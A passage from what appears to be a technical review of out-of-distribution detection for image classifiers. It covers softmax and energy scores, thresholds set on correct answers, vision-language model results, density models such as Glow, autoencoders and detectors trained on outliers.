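Averly and Chao also conclude that errors on shifted images become easier to detect as the classifier gets better at those images. Their plots are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because F1 rises with accuracy even if the detector rejects nothing. Accepting every image in ImageNet-R would give an F1 of 0.53 with ResNet-50 and 0.75 with CLIP's ResNet-50. The softmax detector raised these to 0.70 and 0.80, a much smaller gain for CLIP. It rejected 66% of ResNet-50's errors but only 38% of CLIP's.

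The conclusion is better supported among the classifiers trained on ImageNet. The softmax detector rejected 52% of ResNet-18's errors on ImageNet-R and 81% of ViT-B/16's, though it also rejected more of ViT-B/16's correct answers (19% versus 11%). However, accuracy does not reliably predict detection performance, because some training methods raise accuracy while making the scores less informative.

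### A threshold set on correct answers

The usual threshold accepts 95% of all ID images, including many that the classifier gets wrong. These misclassified images tend to have low scores, so the threshold has to be low to accept them, and it then accepts many new-class images too. Averly and Chao's threshold only has to accept 95% of the *correctly classified* ID images, so it can be higher. Designers can set it with ordinary labelled test data.

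The table shows the effect for ResNet-50. The first two columns of numbers are averages over the eight new-class sets, calculated from the published results.

| Score | New-class images accepted, usual threshold | New-class images accepted, threshold set on correct answers | ID errors accepted, threshold set on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 66% | 49% | 62% |
| Maximum logit | 61% | 46% | 71% |
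| Energy | 61% | 49% | 75% |
| ViM | 62% | 53% | 79% |
| GradNorm | 49% | 46% | 90% |

Softmax gains the most. It is the worst of the five at rejecting new classes under the usual threshold, but it matches energy under the new one. Much of its poor reputation as an OOD detector therefore comes from a test that penalises it for giving low scores to the classifier's own errors. GradNorm gains little because it gives similar scores to right and wrong answers on ID images, so removing the wrong ones barely moves its threshold.

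The new threshold makes the detector stricter, so it rejects more ID images, but it doesn't improve the ranking of any two inputs. Based on the published rates for ResNet-50 with softmax, the detector rejects about 6,500 of the 50,000 ID images, or 13%, instead of 5%. The classifier had misclassified about 4,600 of them, so most of these rejections are useful. Accuracy on the accepted ID images rises from 76% to 83%.

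Setting the threshold on correct answers improves on the usual practice, but the choice of 95% is still arbitrary, and the balanced threshold of Dang and colleagues caught more errors.

### Newer tests with vision-language models

The experiment dates from 2023, and its CLIP models are older. Researchers have since tested parts of it on newer vision-language models, which relate images to text.

*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) shows that how many shifted images a system rejects depends on its classifier. It uses conformal prediction, in which a model gives a set of candidate classes and a calibration step makes the set large enough to contain the true class at a chosen rate. The calibration used ordinary ImageNet images. On sketches, the system declined to answer whenever the set had more than five classes. It answered on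 47% of the sketches with CLIP, 62% with OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and 74% with SigLIP (a related model with a different training method). Among the sketches the system answered on, the set contained the true class 88% to 90% of the time, so the models that answered more often were about as reliable by this measure. The measure is looser than accuracy because the true class only has to be somewhere in the set.

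Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) found similar differences with a real camera in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They displayed 2,000 images on a screen and photographed them under varied lighting and camera settings. Across all the manual settings in their test set, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 50% of the photographs correctly and a large OpenCLIP model 78%. Rejecting every photograph as covariate-shifted would therefore discard correct answers for half of the photographs with the ResNet-50 and for more than three quarters with the OpenCLIP model.

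Baek and colleagues also applied Averly and Chao's labels to the answers of EfficientNet-B0, a small image classifier. The maximum softmax probability separated the classifier's right answers from its errors more clearly than ViM did. ViM even tended to accept photographs taken at settings where the classifier got almost nothing right. On new classes, however, ViM was the best of the five scores they tried. The researchers acknowledge that photographs of a screen differ from photographs of real objects, but the lighting and camera effects are real.

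Results for new classes alone can hide this difference. *ClusterMine* (2025) used a large CLIP model and counted ImageNet-R as in-distribution. A softmax-type score separated ImageNet-R from new classes with an average AUROC of 0.84, and the paper's new method raised this to 0.91. A system that uses the better score will reject more new-class images, but the AUROC does not measure how many of the accepted cartoons and sculptures CLIP labels correctly. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that CLIP-based detectors get worse at finding new classes when covariate shift is also present, although the ranking of the detectors stays the same.

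Methods built to detect new classes do not necessarily find a classifier's errors. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested LoCoOp, which adapts CLIP's text prompts to recognise inputs from unknown classes. LoCoOp was no better at finding CLIP's misclassifications on ImageNet than CoOp, a simpler way of adapting the prompts. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that extra ID training examples did not consistently help such methods detect OOD inputs.

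Softmax confidence itself works less well where CLIP is weak. *ViLU* (2025) compared ways of finding CLIP's errors on 13 image collections and found that the performance of a softmax-type score closely followed CLIP's accuracy. CLIP classified only 35.8% of the satellite images in EuroSAT correctly, and the score's AUROC for detecting errors there was 0.64. Unlike F1, AUROC does not automatically rise with accuracy, so this result is better evidence for Averly and Chao's claim that stronger classifiers make errors easier to find. However, the comparison uses one classifier on different images, and some collections may be harder both to classify and to find errors in.

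Other information can improve on softmax for finding a classifier's errors if the images are not too unusual. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) added a comparison between the test image and labelled example images, which raised the average AUROC for finding CLIP's errors from 0.82 to 0.87 across ten datasets with closely related classes.

Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, tested a similar idea under covariate shift. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class's training images, then combined an image's fit to its predicted class with CLIP's softmax confidence. The AUROC for detecting errors rose from 0.81 to 0.86 on ImageNetV2 and rose slightly on digitally corrupted images, but fell from 0.76 to 0.69 on ImageNet-A. Lin and colleagues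 take this as a limit of methods that rely on training data. If a classifier is often right on images unlike its training set, a score based on similarity to that set can lower confidence in correct predictions.

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, help to explain why softmax compares well with scores that use the level of the logits. They took the two largest logits, $\ell_{(1)}$ and $\ell_{(2)}$, and calculated their average $\mu$ and their difference $\delta$:

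$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\ell_{(1)} + \ell_{(2)}\big), \qquad \delta = \ell_{(1)} - \ell_{(2)}, \qquad \ell_{(1)} = \mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta$$

The average reflects how well the image matches the class descriptions in general, and the difference, called the margin, reflects how clearly it matches one class better than the next. The maximum logit combines the two. Softmax confidence depends only on differences between logits, and with two classes it ranks images exactly as the margin does. The margin ranked errors better than the maximum logit in all nine combinations of model and prompt style, which included two CLIP models and SigLIP. On NICO++, a dataset of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, using the maximum logit instead of the margin raised the error rate among accepted images by about four percentage points, with thresholds meant to accept 80% of images.

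The margin can also reject some kinds of image far more often than others. Sahoo and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images of land and water birds against land or water backgrounds. At the same 80% setting, the margin accepted images from the worst-affected combination of bird and background 13 to 22 percentage points less often than images overall. With the maximum logit, the gap was only 4 to 6 points, but the overall error rate was about two points higher. Putting the same bird on a different background changed the margin. The maximum logit's advantage did not carry over to NICO++, where it narrowed the gap by a few points for two of the models, left it about the same for the third, and increased errors for all three.

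## Whether correct answers on unfamiliar inputs should be let through

Under Averly and Chao's labels, a detector should accept a shifted image whenever the classifier gets it right. Researchers disagree about this rule because they disagree about what a detector is for. Some want it to reject only the classifier's errors. Others think a classifier should cope with changes of appearance, so a detector should flag only new classes. Still others argue that some changes of appearance remove the evidence needed for an answer, and that even a correct answer should not be trusted in those cases.

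### Rejecting errors and nothing else

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, argue that a detector should keep an input if the classifier's answer matches what a person would expect, and reject it otherwise. They redefine "in-distribution" to mean only the distribution of training images that the classifier gets right. In practice, they use the test images' labels as a stand-in for human expectations, so their rule is the same as Averly and Chao's.

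Their measure is the *detection error rate* (DER), which counts both kinds of mistake equally:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\text{right answers rejected} + \text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

Like Averly and Chao, they set the threshold using correctly classified images, but they take these images from the training set. They choose the threshold so that either 99% (DER99) or 95% (DER95) of these images pass.

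Zhu and colleagues tested nine detectors with 45 ImageNet classifiers on eight image sets. Four sets contained new classes. The other four were ImageNet's validation images, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, which consists of digitally corrupted copies of the validation images. They found that no detector consistently beat the maximum softmax probability by a large margin, and concluded that the field may have overestimated its progress since 2017.

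The table gives DER99 for some of the detectors with ResNet-50. KNN scores an image by its distance from nearby training images in feature space. The last two rows, which are not from the paper, show what would happen without any detector. They are calculated from ResNet-50's accuracy, and their averages are estimates.

| Rule | Ordinary ImageNet images | ImageNet-R | Average over eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|
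| Maximum softmax probability | 18.8% | 31.6% | 31.6% |
| Energy | 22.8% | 34.3% | 39.6% |
| ViM | 24.2% | 36.9% | 46.7% |
| GradNorm | 25.6% | 52.5% | 48.4% |
| KNN | 25.8% | 62.4% | 69.2% |
| Accept everything | 23.9% | 63.8% | about 72% |
| Reject everything | 76.1% | 36.2% | about 28% |

On ordinary images, five of the nine detectors did worse than accepting everything, because they rejected more right answers than wrong ones. The averages are harder to interpret because half of the sets contain only new classes, where a system that never answers makes no mistakes. As a result, rejecting everything beats all nine detectors on average at this threshold. At the stricter 95% threshold, the average for softmax falls to 22.1%, and ReAct does slightly better at 20.9%. The ranking therefore depends on the threshold and on the mix of test images, although softmax stays close to the best in both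 cases.

Like Averly and Chao, Zhu and colleagues found that softmax does better when misclassified images don't count as in-distribution. When they counted all validation images as in-distribution, softmax's false acceptance rate with ResNet-50 was 27.5 percentage points higher than GradNorm's. When they counted only the correctly classified ones, it was 16.6 points lower.

The choice of classifier often mattered more than the choice of detector. At the 99% threshold, ViM on VGG19, an older convolutional network, accepted 99% of the images in iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs. On Swin-B, a transformer, it accepted 1%. Softmax varied less but was not always best. On SENet154, another convolutional network, its average DER99 was 28.7%, compared with 23.8% for ViM. Zhu and colleagues recommend treating the classifier as part of any proposed detection method, because a detector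 that works well on one network may fail on another.

### Leaving changes of appearance to the classifier

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) is the main statement of the view that detectors should flag only new classes. It argues that rejecting inputs because of covariate shift contradicts the main aim of machine learning, which is to work on inputs beyond the training data. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) follows the same rule and gives the example that a classifier should still recognise a dog in a blurry photograph.

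One of the three test collections in the 2022 paper represents a system that looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its training images, 2,443 positive and 2,501 negative, come from one image bank in the Valencia region of Spain. The detector should also accept 132 positive X-rays from a second source and 243 from Hannover Medical School, since a useful system has to work with other hospitals' machines. It should reject bone X-rays, CT scans and photographs of everyday objects.

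Existing detectors often fail this kind of test. In the paper's collection of digits, the energy score treated images of clothing, textures and scenes as familiar along with the digits. Yang, Zhou and Liu therefore designed a score, SEM, that tries to ignore style. They assume that an image's features $x$ combine a part $x_s$ that carries meaning with an independent part $x_n$ that carries style, so that $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$ and

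$$\log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

They estimate $p(x)$ from the network's late features, and $p(x_n)$ from the mean and standard deviation of each feature map in the first layer, which mostly reflect style. An odd contrast or texture lowers both terms on the right, so the subtraction should cancel its effect. The cancellation depends on the assumption of independence, which fails if some classes usually appear in a particular style.

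A detector could pass these tests and still let many errors through. In the digits collection, a small network trained on handwritten digits has to accept 26,032 house-number photographs as familiar, and the detection measures don't take into account whether it reads them correctly. The X-rays from the two other hospitals are all positive, so they can't be used to measure how often the classifier would wrongly diagnose healthy patients there. Leaving covariate shift to the classifier makes sense as a goal for training, but when a finished classifier performs poorly on X-rays from a new hospital, this approach means accepting its errors until someone improves it.

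It is also difficult to build a detector that rejects new classes without rejecting shifted images. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared seven detection algorithms and found that all of them scored many covariate-shifted images as more suspicious than images from new classes. Any threshold that rejected a large share of the new classes also rejected a large share of the shifted images the classifier had labelled correctly. This is a problem for both views discussed so far, since both would accept those images.

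### Right answers without evidence

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, object to leaving all covariate shift to the classifier. The paper is mainly about which visible marks detectors overlook, but its supplement discusses what they should reject. The researchers argue that some shifts make the task ill-posed because they hide, distort or remove what a reliable clinical decision depends on, even though the set of possible diagnoses is unchanged. The classifier may still answer confidently, and may be right by coincidence, but they want the detector to reject the input anyway.

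One of their examples is a classifier that labels skin lesions as malignant or benign. They trained it on images without ink, but doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion. Its accuracy was 20 percentage points lower on images with purple ink than on ordinary test images, and 9 points lower on images with black ink.

The argument about coincidence is strongest when there are few classes. Suppose that ink completely covers the lesion in 100 images and the classifier guesses at random between its two answers. It will be right about 50 times. A rule that accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones would require the detector to tell these guesses apart, but nothing in the images distinguishes them. The detector should reject all 100, even though its rejection precision would then be only about 50%. A random guess among 1,000 equally likely classes would be right about once in 1,000 times,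 so this problem is much smaller on ImageNet, unless the classifier has narrowed the choice to a few similar breeds of dog.

Correctness on a single input is therefore a noisy target, but accuracy over a group of similar inputs is much less noisy. With two classes, random guesses produce about as many right answers as wrong ones. If a classifier is wrong on only 5% of the X-rays from another hospital, at most about 5% of its answers there are likely to be lucky, so it would be a mistake to reject all of its right answers because some might be luck. The skin classifier's loss of 20 points is more worrying because, if it came from guessing, at least another 20 in every 100 answers would be right by luck.

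The accuracy figures do not show that this is what happened. The ink may have misled the classifier without hiding the lesion, or the lesions doctors marked may have been harder to diagnose. In either case, a detector that rejected only errors would also reject many inked images. The views differ on the inked images that the classifier gets right, and accuracy alone cannot show which of those answers were supported by evidence.

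Group accuracy can also include answers that are right for a bad reason. Anthony and colleagues cite earlier work in which unfamiliar marks led classifiers to give confident predictions, and they note that some marks correlate with a particular class. If doctors at one clinic mostly draw around malignant lesions, a classifier that treats ink as a sign of malignancy could be right on most of that clinic's inked images. Its accuracy there would not predict its failure at a clinic that marks every lesion.

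The supplement places inputs with missing evidence outside the model's scope. It takes this phrase from Guérin and colleagues, but their definition would count lucky guesses as in scope. Zhu and colleagues' appeal to human expectations fits the objection better, since no dermatologist would expect a diagnosis from a lesion covered in ink. But their evaluation uses the label in place of that expectation, so it doesn't separate lucky guesses from correct answers based on evidence.

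Anthony and colleagues acknowledge that shifts range from harmless corruptions to marks that make the task impossible, with no agreed boundary between them. They therefore specify which images count as OOD in each experiment. This works for a study, but designers must still decide how much a shift may hide before the detector should reject the image.

### What is known when the detector has to decide

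Rejecting only errors is also difficult in practice, because nobody knows whether the classifier's answer is right when an input arrives. The detector has to estimate this from other inputs, and checking the estimate requires labels for the new kind of input. Zhu and colleagues set their thresholds on training images, so they need no new labels for that step, but they still need labels to find out how many errors the threshold lets through.

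Anthony and colleagues point out that an image's records usually show whether it comes from a new hospital or machine, so this kind of shift can be identified without an image-based detector. The hospital can then label a sample from the new source and measure the classifier's accuracy on it. Ink in an image does not appear in the records, so detecting it requires either a person to look at the image or an image-based detector.

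Flagging unfamiliar inputs may be useful even when the classifier labels them correctly. In novelty detection, a field close to OOD detection, researchers value unusual inputs as material for further study or training. The survey by Yang and colleagues mentions planetary exploration as one use. Engineers can also learn from a rise in unfamiliar inputs that a camera has changed or that the training data are out of date. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds that different kinds of covariate shift call for different responses, so it can help to identify the kind of shift as well as detect it.

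None of these uses requires the system to withhold an answer. It can give the answer and record the unusual input for someone to examine later. A gradual change in the inputs shows up in the scores of many images together, so rejecting each image adds no evidence of the change. The need for alarms is therefore a reason to measure how unfamiliar inputs are, but not to reject them unless the answer itself is in doubt.

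Rejections usually take up human time. If a person has to handle every rejected input, the number of inputs handled per error avoided is one divided by the rejection precision. Rejecting every ImageNet-R image would mean about eight human decisions per error avoided for the largest CLIP model, and fewer than two for the ordinary ResNet-50. This work may be acceptable where an error can kill someone and a specialist is available. If nobody can take over in time, a rejection leaves the system without an answer in what may be a critical situation.

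### Choosing by application

Rejecting only the classifier's errors suits applications with many classes, where users can soon tell whether an answer is right and a rare lucky guess does little harm. For the food classifier, for example, the detector should accept a badly lit photograph of a pizza if the classifier recognises it, but reject a selfie or a well-lit photograph of lasagne that the classifier labels as moussaka. Users' corrections can provide the labels needed to check the detector.

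Researchers draw opposite conclusions about whether a detector should accept unfamiliar inputs in medicine. In their survey, Yang and colleagues define OOD inputs as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize", which leaves the decision partly to the designers. For medical images, they favour rejecting anything unlike the training data. Yet three of the four researchers, Yang, Zhou and Liu, also wrote in another paper that a detector should accept chest X-rays from other hospitals.

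Both recommendations can hold, depending on whether the input still shows the evidence the classifier needs. An X-ray from another hospital's machine normally still shows the lungs. If tests on labelled images from that hospital, including images of healthy patients, show that the classifier works there, the detector should let its X-rays through and reject only images such as bone scans, which the classifier was never meant to diagnose. Ink across a skin lesion, however, may cover what the diagnosis depends on. A clinic then has good reason to reject the image even if the classifier would have been right, especially since a new photograph without the ink is easy to take.

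The survey's strictest case is a game-playing agent that its designers never intended to use outside its training environment. If the rules or surroundings change, the designers may want the agent to stop even when its next move would be good.

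## Detectors that never see the classifier

A detector needs some information about what its classifier can do to accept a correct answer on an unfamiliar input. Detectors without this information include density models, autoencoders and networks trained to tell the classifier's training images from outliers. Engineers train these detectors on the classifier's training images, sometimes with a sample of outliers added, and could do so before the classifier exists.

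### Scoring an image by its likelihood

A density model learns a function $p(x)$ that is high where training images are common and low where they are rare. The system then rejects any image whose density is too low, on the reasoning that the classifier was trained on too few similar images to classify it reliably. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues cite a 1994 paper by Bishop for this idea and test it on modern networks.

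Their main model, Glow, is a *flow*, a network $g$ whose output has as many numbers as its input and can be converted back exactly. It scores an image in three steps:

1. The network turns the image $x$ into a list of numbers $z = g(x)$.
2. A fixed bell-shaped distribution $p_Z$ gives the density of $z$.
3. A correction accounts for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$.

In logarithms, the steps add up to

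$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z\big(g(x)\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right|$$

Training adjusts $g$ to maximize the average of this quantity over the training images. The formula includes neither class labels nor the classifier's predictions.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They used each model to score test images from its own dataset and from a different one. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means the image is more probable under the model.

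| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.96 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.39 |

Both models assigned higher likelihood to images from the dataset they were not trained on. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of about 1.07 bits per value makes the density of a typical house-number image about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A detector that rejects low-density images would therefore reject the photographs before the house numbers.

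The whole range of SVHN scores was higher, so a few odd images did not cause this. Two other kinds of density model behaved the same way, and a Glow trained on ImageNet also assigned higher probability to SVHN images than to ImageNet images. However, a Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images.

Nalisnick and colleagues examined the two terms of the formula to find the cause. The first was slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be, but the correction for stretching was higher and outweighed it. When they restricted the network so that this correction was the same for every image, SVHN still got the higher likelihood. They explain the gap partly by the location and variance of the data. To see how variance can produce such a gap, suppose every value in an ID image comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every value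 in an OOD image comes from one with the same mean and half the standard deviation. The OOD values lie closer to the peak of the ID curve, so even a perfect model of the ID images gives the OOD images a log-likelihood that is higher by about 0.54 bits per value on average.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that, across twelve datasets, simple images got the highest likelihoods and complex ones the lowest. The paper therefore uses an estimate of each image's complexity in its detection score. Without such a correction, a detector could favor images that are harder for the classifier to label. Blurring a photograph, or brightening it until large areas turn white, makes it harder to label but also removes detail, which probably raises its likelihood. This is an inference from the pattern, not a measured result.

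### Low density and the odds of being out-of-distribution

*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) includes among its falsehoods the belief that $p(x)$ should be lower on OOD data. Bayes' rule shows what is missing. The odds that an input is OOD are

$$\frac{P(\mathrm{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\mathrm{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ood}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{id}}(x)} \cdot \frac{P(\mathrm{OOD})}{P(\mathrm{ID})}$$

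and a density model estimates only $p_{\mathrm{id}}(x)$. An input can be rare among ID data and still rarer among OOD data, in which case a low density is no reason to suspect it.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with single numbers instead of images. ID inputs come from a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs from one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The inputs 3 and −3 have the same ID density, so a density detector gives them the same score. Yet the OOD density is about 55 times higher than the ID density at 3 and about 3,000 times lower at −3.

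In this example, the exact ID density gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, whose curve is centred far to the left, approaches 0.92 because its density falls steadily from left to right and so ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio. Improving that model's fit to the ID data would therefore make the detector worse.

Li and colleagues also imagine a training set with equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and ten of cat. Each dog breed is then about 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures these frequencies will score a typical dog as far more unusual than a typical cat, although both are familiar animals and the classifier may label both correctly. The researchers argue that a detector should model a coarser description of the input that leaves out such differences. But the right description depends on what the designers want to reject,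 and they may find this hard to specify even when they know it.

### Densities after re-encoding

Density also depends on how the data are encoded. Suppose a pixel's brightness $v$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If we store $u = \sqrt{v}$ instead, we lose no information, but the density becomes $2u$. A dark pixel with $v = 0.01$ now has a density of 0.2, and a bright one with $v = 0.81$ has a density of 1.8. Measured by density, the bright pixel is now nine times as familiar as the dark one, although the picture has not changed.

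In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) give the general rule. If $r$ is an invertible re-encoding, then

$$p_{r(X)}\big(r(x)\big) = p_X(x)\left|\det \frac{\partial r}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

The density falls where the re-encoding $r$ spreads points apart and rises where it brings them together. Under weak conditions, some re-encoding makes the density the same at every point, so the detector can't use it to rank inputs. Other re-encodings can reverse the original ranking. Le Lan and Dinh argue that a sound detector, given unlimited data, should give the same result for an input under any such encoding.

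Correctness meets this requirement, because converting a re-encoded image back and running the same classifier gives the same answer. The ratio $p_{\mathrm{ood}}(x)/p_{\mathrm{id}}(x)$ also meets it, because re-encoding multiplies both densities by the same factor. A density detector meets it only if the designers have a reason to prefer one encoding.

### Whether a more accurate density model would help

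In many dimensions, the region of highest density may contain almost none of the data, so OOD images can have high density. If 3,072 values are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the all-zero list has the highest density, but samples almost always lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ units away from it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes checking whether an input lies in the *typical set*, where a model's samples usually fall, and reports success on many of the cases where likelihood had failed. It also reports that results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models.

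Li and colleagues object that whether an input counts as unusual depends on which property the detector measures. The all-zero list is very unusual in its distance from the origin but ordinary in the average of its values, which is close to zero for real samples too.

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that SVHN images should have zero density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, rather than high density, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from CIFAR-10, however many images they drew. They attribute the high likelihood that models assign to SVHN images to model error. If the two distributions share no possible images, a perfect density model separates them completely.

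Le Lan and Dinh reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the problem persists even with perfect models, because they start from a different assumption. They assume that every possible input has some positive density, whereas Zhang and colleagues' argument relies on a density of exactly zero, which stays zero under any re-encoding. In practice, a flow like Glow gives every image a positive density, so its ranking of house numbers depends on how it extrapolates to regions where it had no training data.

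Zhang and colleagues' explanation is convincing for house numbers but applies less well to covariate shift. A slightly dark or blurred photograph could easily have been in CIFAR-10, so the ID and OOD distributions overlap. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the two overlap, no detector can separate them perfectly, and a wrong density model can beat the true one, as in Li and colleagues' example with two bell curves. Classifiers also often get these mildly altered photographs right.

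They also prove that for any detector that scores one input at a time, some OOD distribution exists on which it does no better than chance. For example, if the ID data are rolls of a fair die and the detector scores each roll by its ID probability, every roll scores 1/6. Rolls of a loaded die that always lands on six get the same score, so the detector cannot distinguish the two dice from a single roll. A different score might, but it would fail on some other loaded die. Anyone who claims that a detector works therefore needs to specify which OOD inputs it is meant to catch.

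Newer generative models still have these problems. Li and colleagues trained flows of various sizes on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows that fitted the faces worst were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point a better fit lowered the AUROC. They also tested the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, by adding noise to an image and measuring how well the model removed it. This score detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on textures, because the model often restored them accurately although it had not trained on them.

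*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) uses a partly trained Glow model and computes its score from the model's gradients, layer by layer. With this score, partly trained models mostly outperformed fully trained ones, especially when the OOD images had very different content from the training images. Stopping early would not fix a score based on likelihood, since Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN received higher likelihoods throughout training.

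### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder compresses an image $x$ into a shorter list of numbers and rebuilds it as $\hat{x}$. Training on ID images minimises the *reconstruction error*, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Designers assume this error will be larger for OOD images, because the list has room only for patterns common in the training images.

Detection by reconstruction error requires an autoencoder to rebuild OOD images less accurately than training images, which often doesn't happen. In *READ*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and found that it rebuilt simple OOD images, such as house numbers, better than the training images. It rebuilt OOD images of similar complexity about equally well, and only more detailed ones had larger errors. Density models have much the same bias towards simple images.

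Their own detector measures the error with the help of the classifier. It still trains the autoencoder separately, but passes both the original and the rebuilt image through the classifier and compares their features. With $h(x)$ for the features, $\hat\mu_c$ for the class means and $\hat\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, as in the Mahalanobis score, the squared distance between two feature lists is

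$$d(u,v) = (u-v)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(u-v)$$

and the detector rejects an image when the following sum is large:

$$R(x) = \min_c d\big(h(x),\hat\mu_c\big) + \lambda\, d\big(h(x),h(\hat{x})\big)$$

The first term is the usual Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. The second is large when rebuilding the image changes the features the classifier extracts from it. A flaw in the rebuilt image therefore increases this term only if it affects those features, whereas plain reconstruction error counts every pixel equally. Replacing the classifier also changes this score but not the plain reconstruction error.

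The weight $\lambda$ compensates for the bias towards simple images. A standard lossless compression program measures each image's complexity. If the result falls within the range of the training images, excluding the simplest and most complex 5%, $\lambda$ is 0.5; otherwise it is 1. The method also adds a small perturbation to the input, as ODIN does.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method, which they call READ-MD, on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of OOD images each detector accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of ID images.

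| OOD images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis | Energy | READ-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes, resized | 52.0% | 34.1% | 27.9% | 9.4% |
| Textures | 59.5% | 18.0% | 52.5% | 10.3% |
| SVHN | 48.3% | 15.3% | 35.4% | 12.0% |
| Places365 scenes | 60.5% | 74.2% | 40.9% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.9% | 71.8% | 50.5% | 76.5% |
| Average of nine sets | 55.2% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 28.5% |

READ-MD had the best average by almost ten percentage points, but it accepted about three quarters of the images from Places365 and CIFAR-100, more than any other detector. CIFAR-100 contains small object photographs much like those in CIFAR-10, but of different objects. Neither the distance to the nearest class nor the autoencoder detects many of them, so adding the two does not help.

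Across the nine sets, the class distance alone accepted 46.3% of OOD images, and the autoencoder's feature-based reconstruction error alone accepted 55.3%. Their plain sum accepted 37.6%, so the autoencoder added useful information despite being the weaker detector. The complexity weight and the perturbation account for the rest of the improvement. In a version that retrains the classifier, the autoencoder helped much less, reducing the share of OOD images accepted from 13.7% to 12.4%.

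None of these figures measures how well a detector finds the classifier's errors. The WideResNet classifies 94.85% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the test counts the roughly 515 it misclassifies as images the detector should accept. READ-MD uses the classifier's features, which might help it find such errors, but the published results do not show whether it does.

### Training on sample outliers

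The most direct approach is to collect some outliers and train a network to distinguish them from the training images. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, show how misleading the usual test of such a detector can be. Their procedure, called OD-test, uses three datasets:

1. Choose a source dataset, such as CIFAR-10, as the ID data.
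2. Use a second dataset as sample outliers, either to train the detector or to set its threshold.
3. Test the detector on the source and a third dataset that it has not encountered before.

The test contains equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so guessing is 50% accurate. Shafaei and colleagues ran each method on 308 combinations of datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to photographs.

A two-class network was almost perfect when the test outliers came from the same dataset as the training outliers, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when they came from a third dataset. It had learned what separates the source from one set of outliers, and those differences often did not apply to another set. Methods with more freedom to adapt to the training outliers generally lost more accuracy.

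Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added an "unseen" class to a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The classifier then recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

OD-test also tested the other detectors in this section. Thresholding an autoencoder's reconstruction error worked almost perfectly with MNIST as the source but much less well with complex photographs. It still beat PixelCNN++, a density model that predicts each pixel from earlier ones, on every source dataset. PixelCNN++ was sometimes worse than guessing. ODIN, which uses the classifier's outputs, was the best method on high-dimensional images, but its average accuracy was below 80%. These results are from 2019 or earlier, and stronger networks would probably improve some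 of them.

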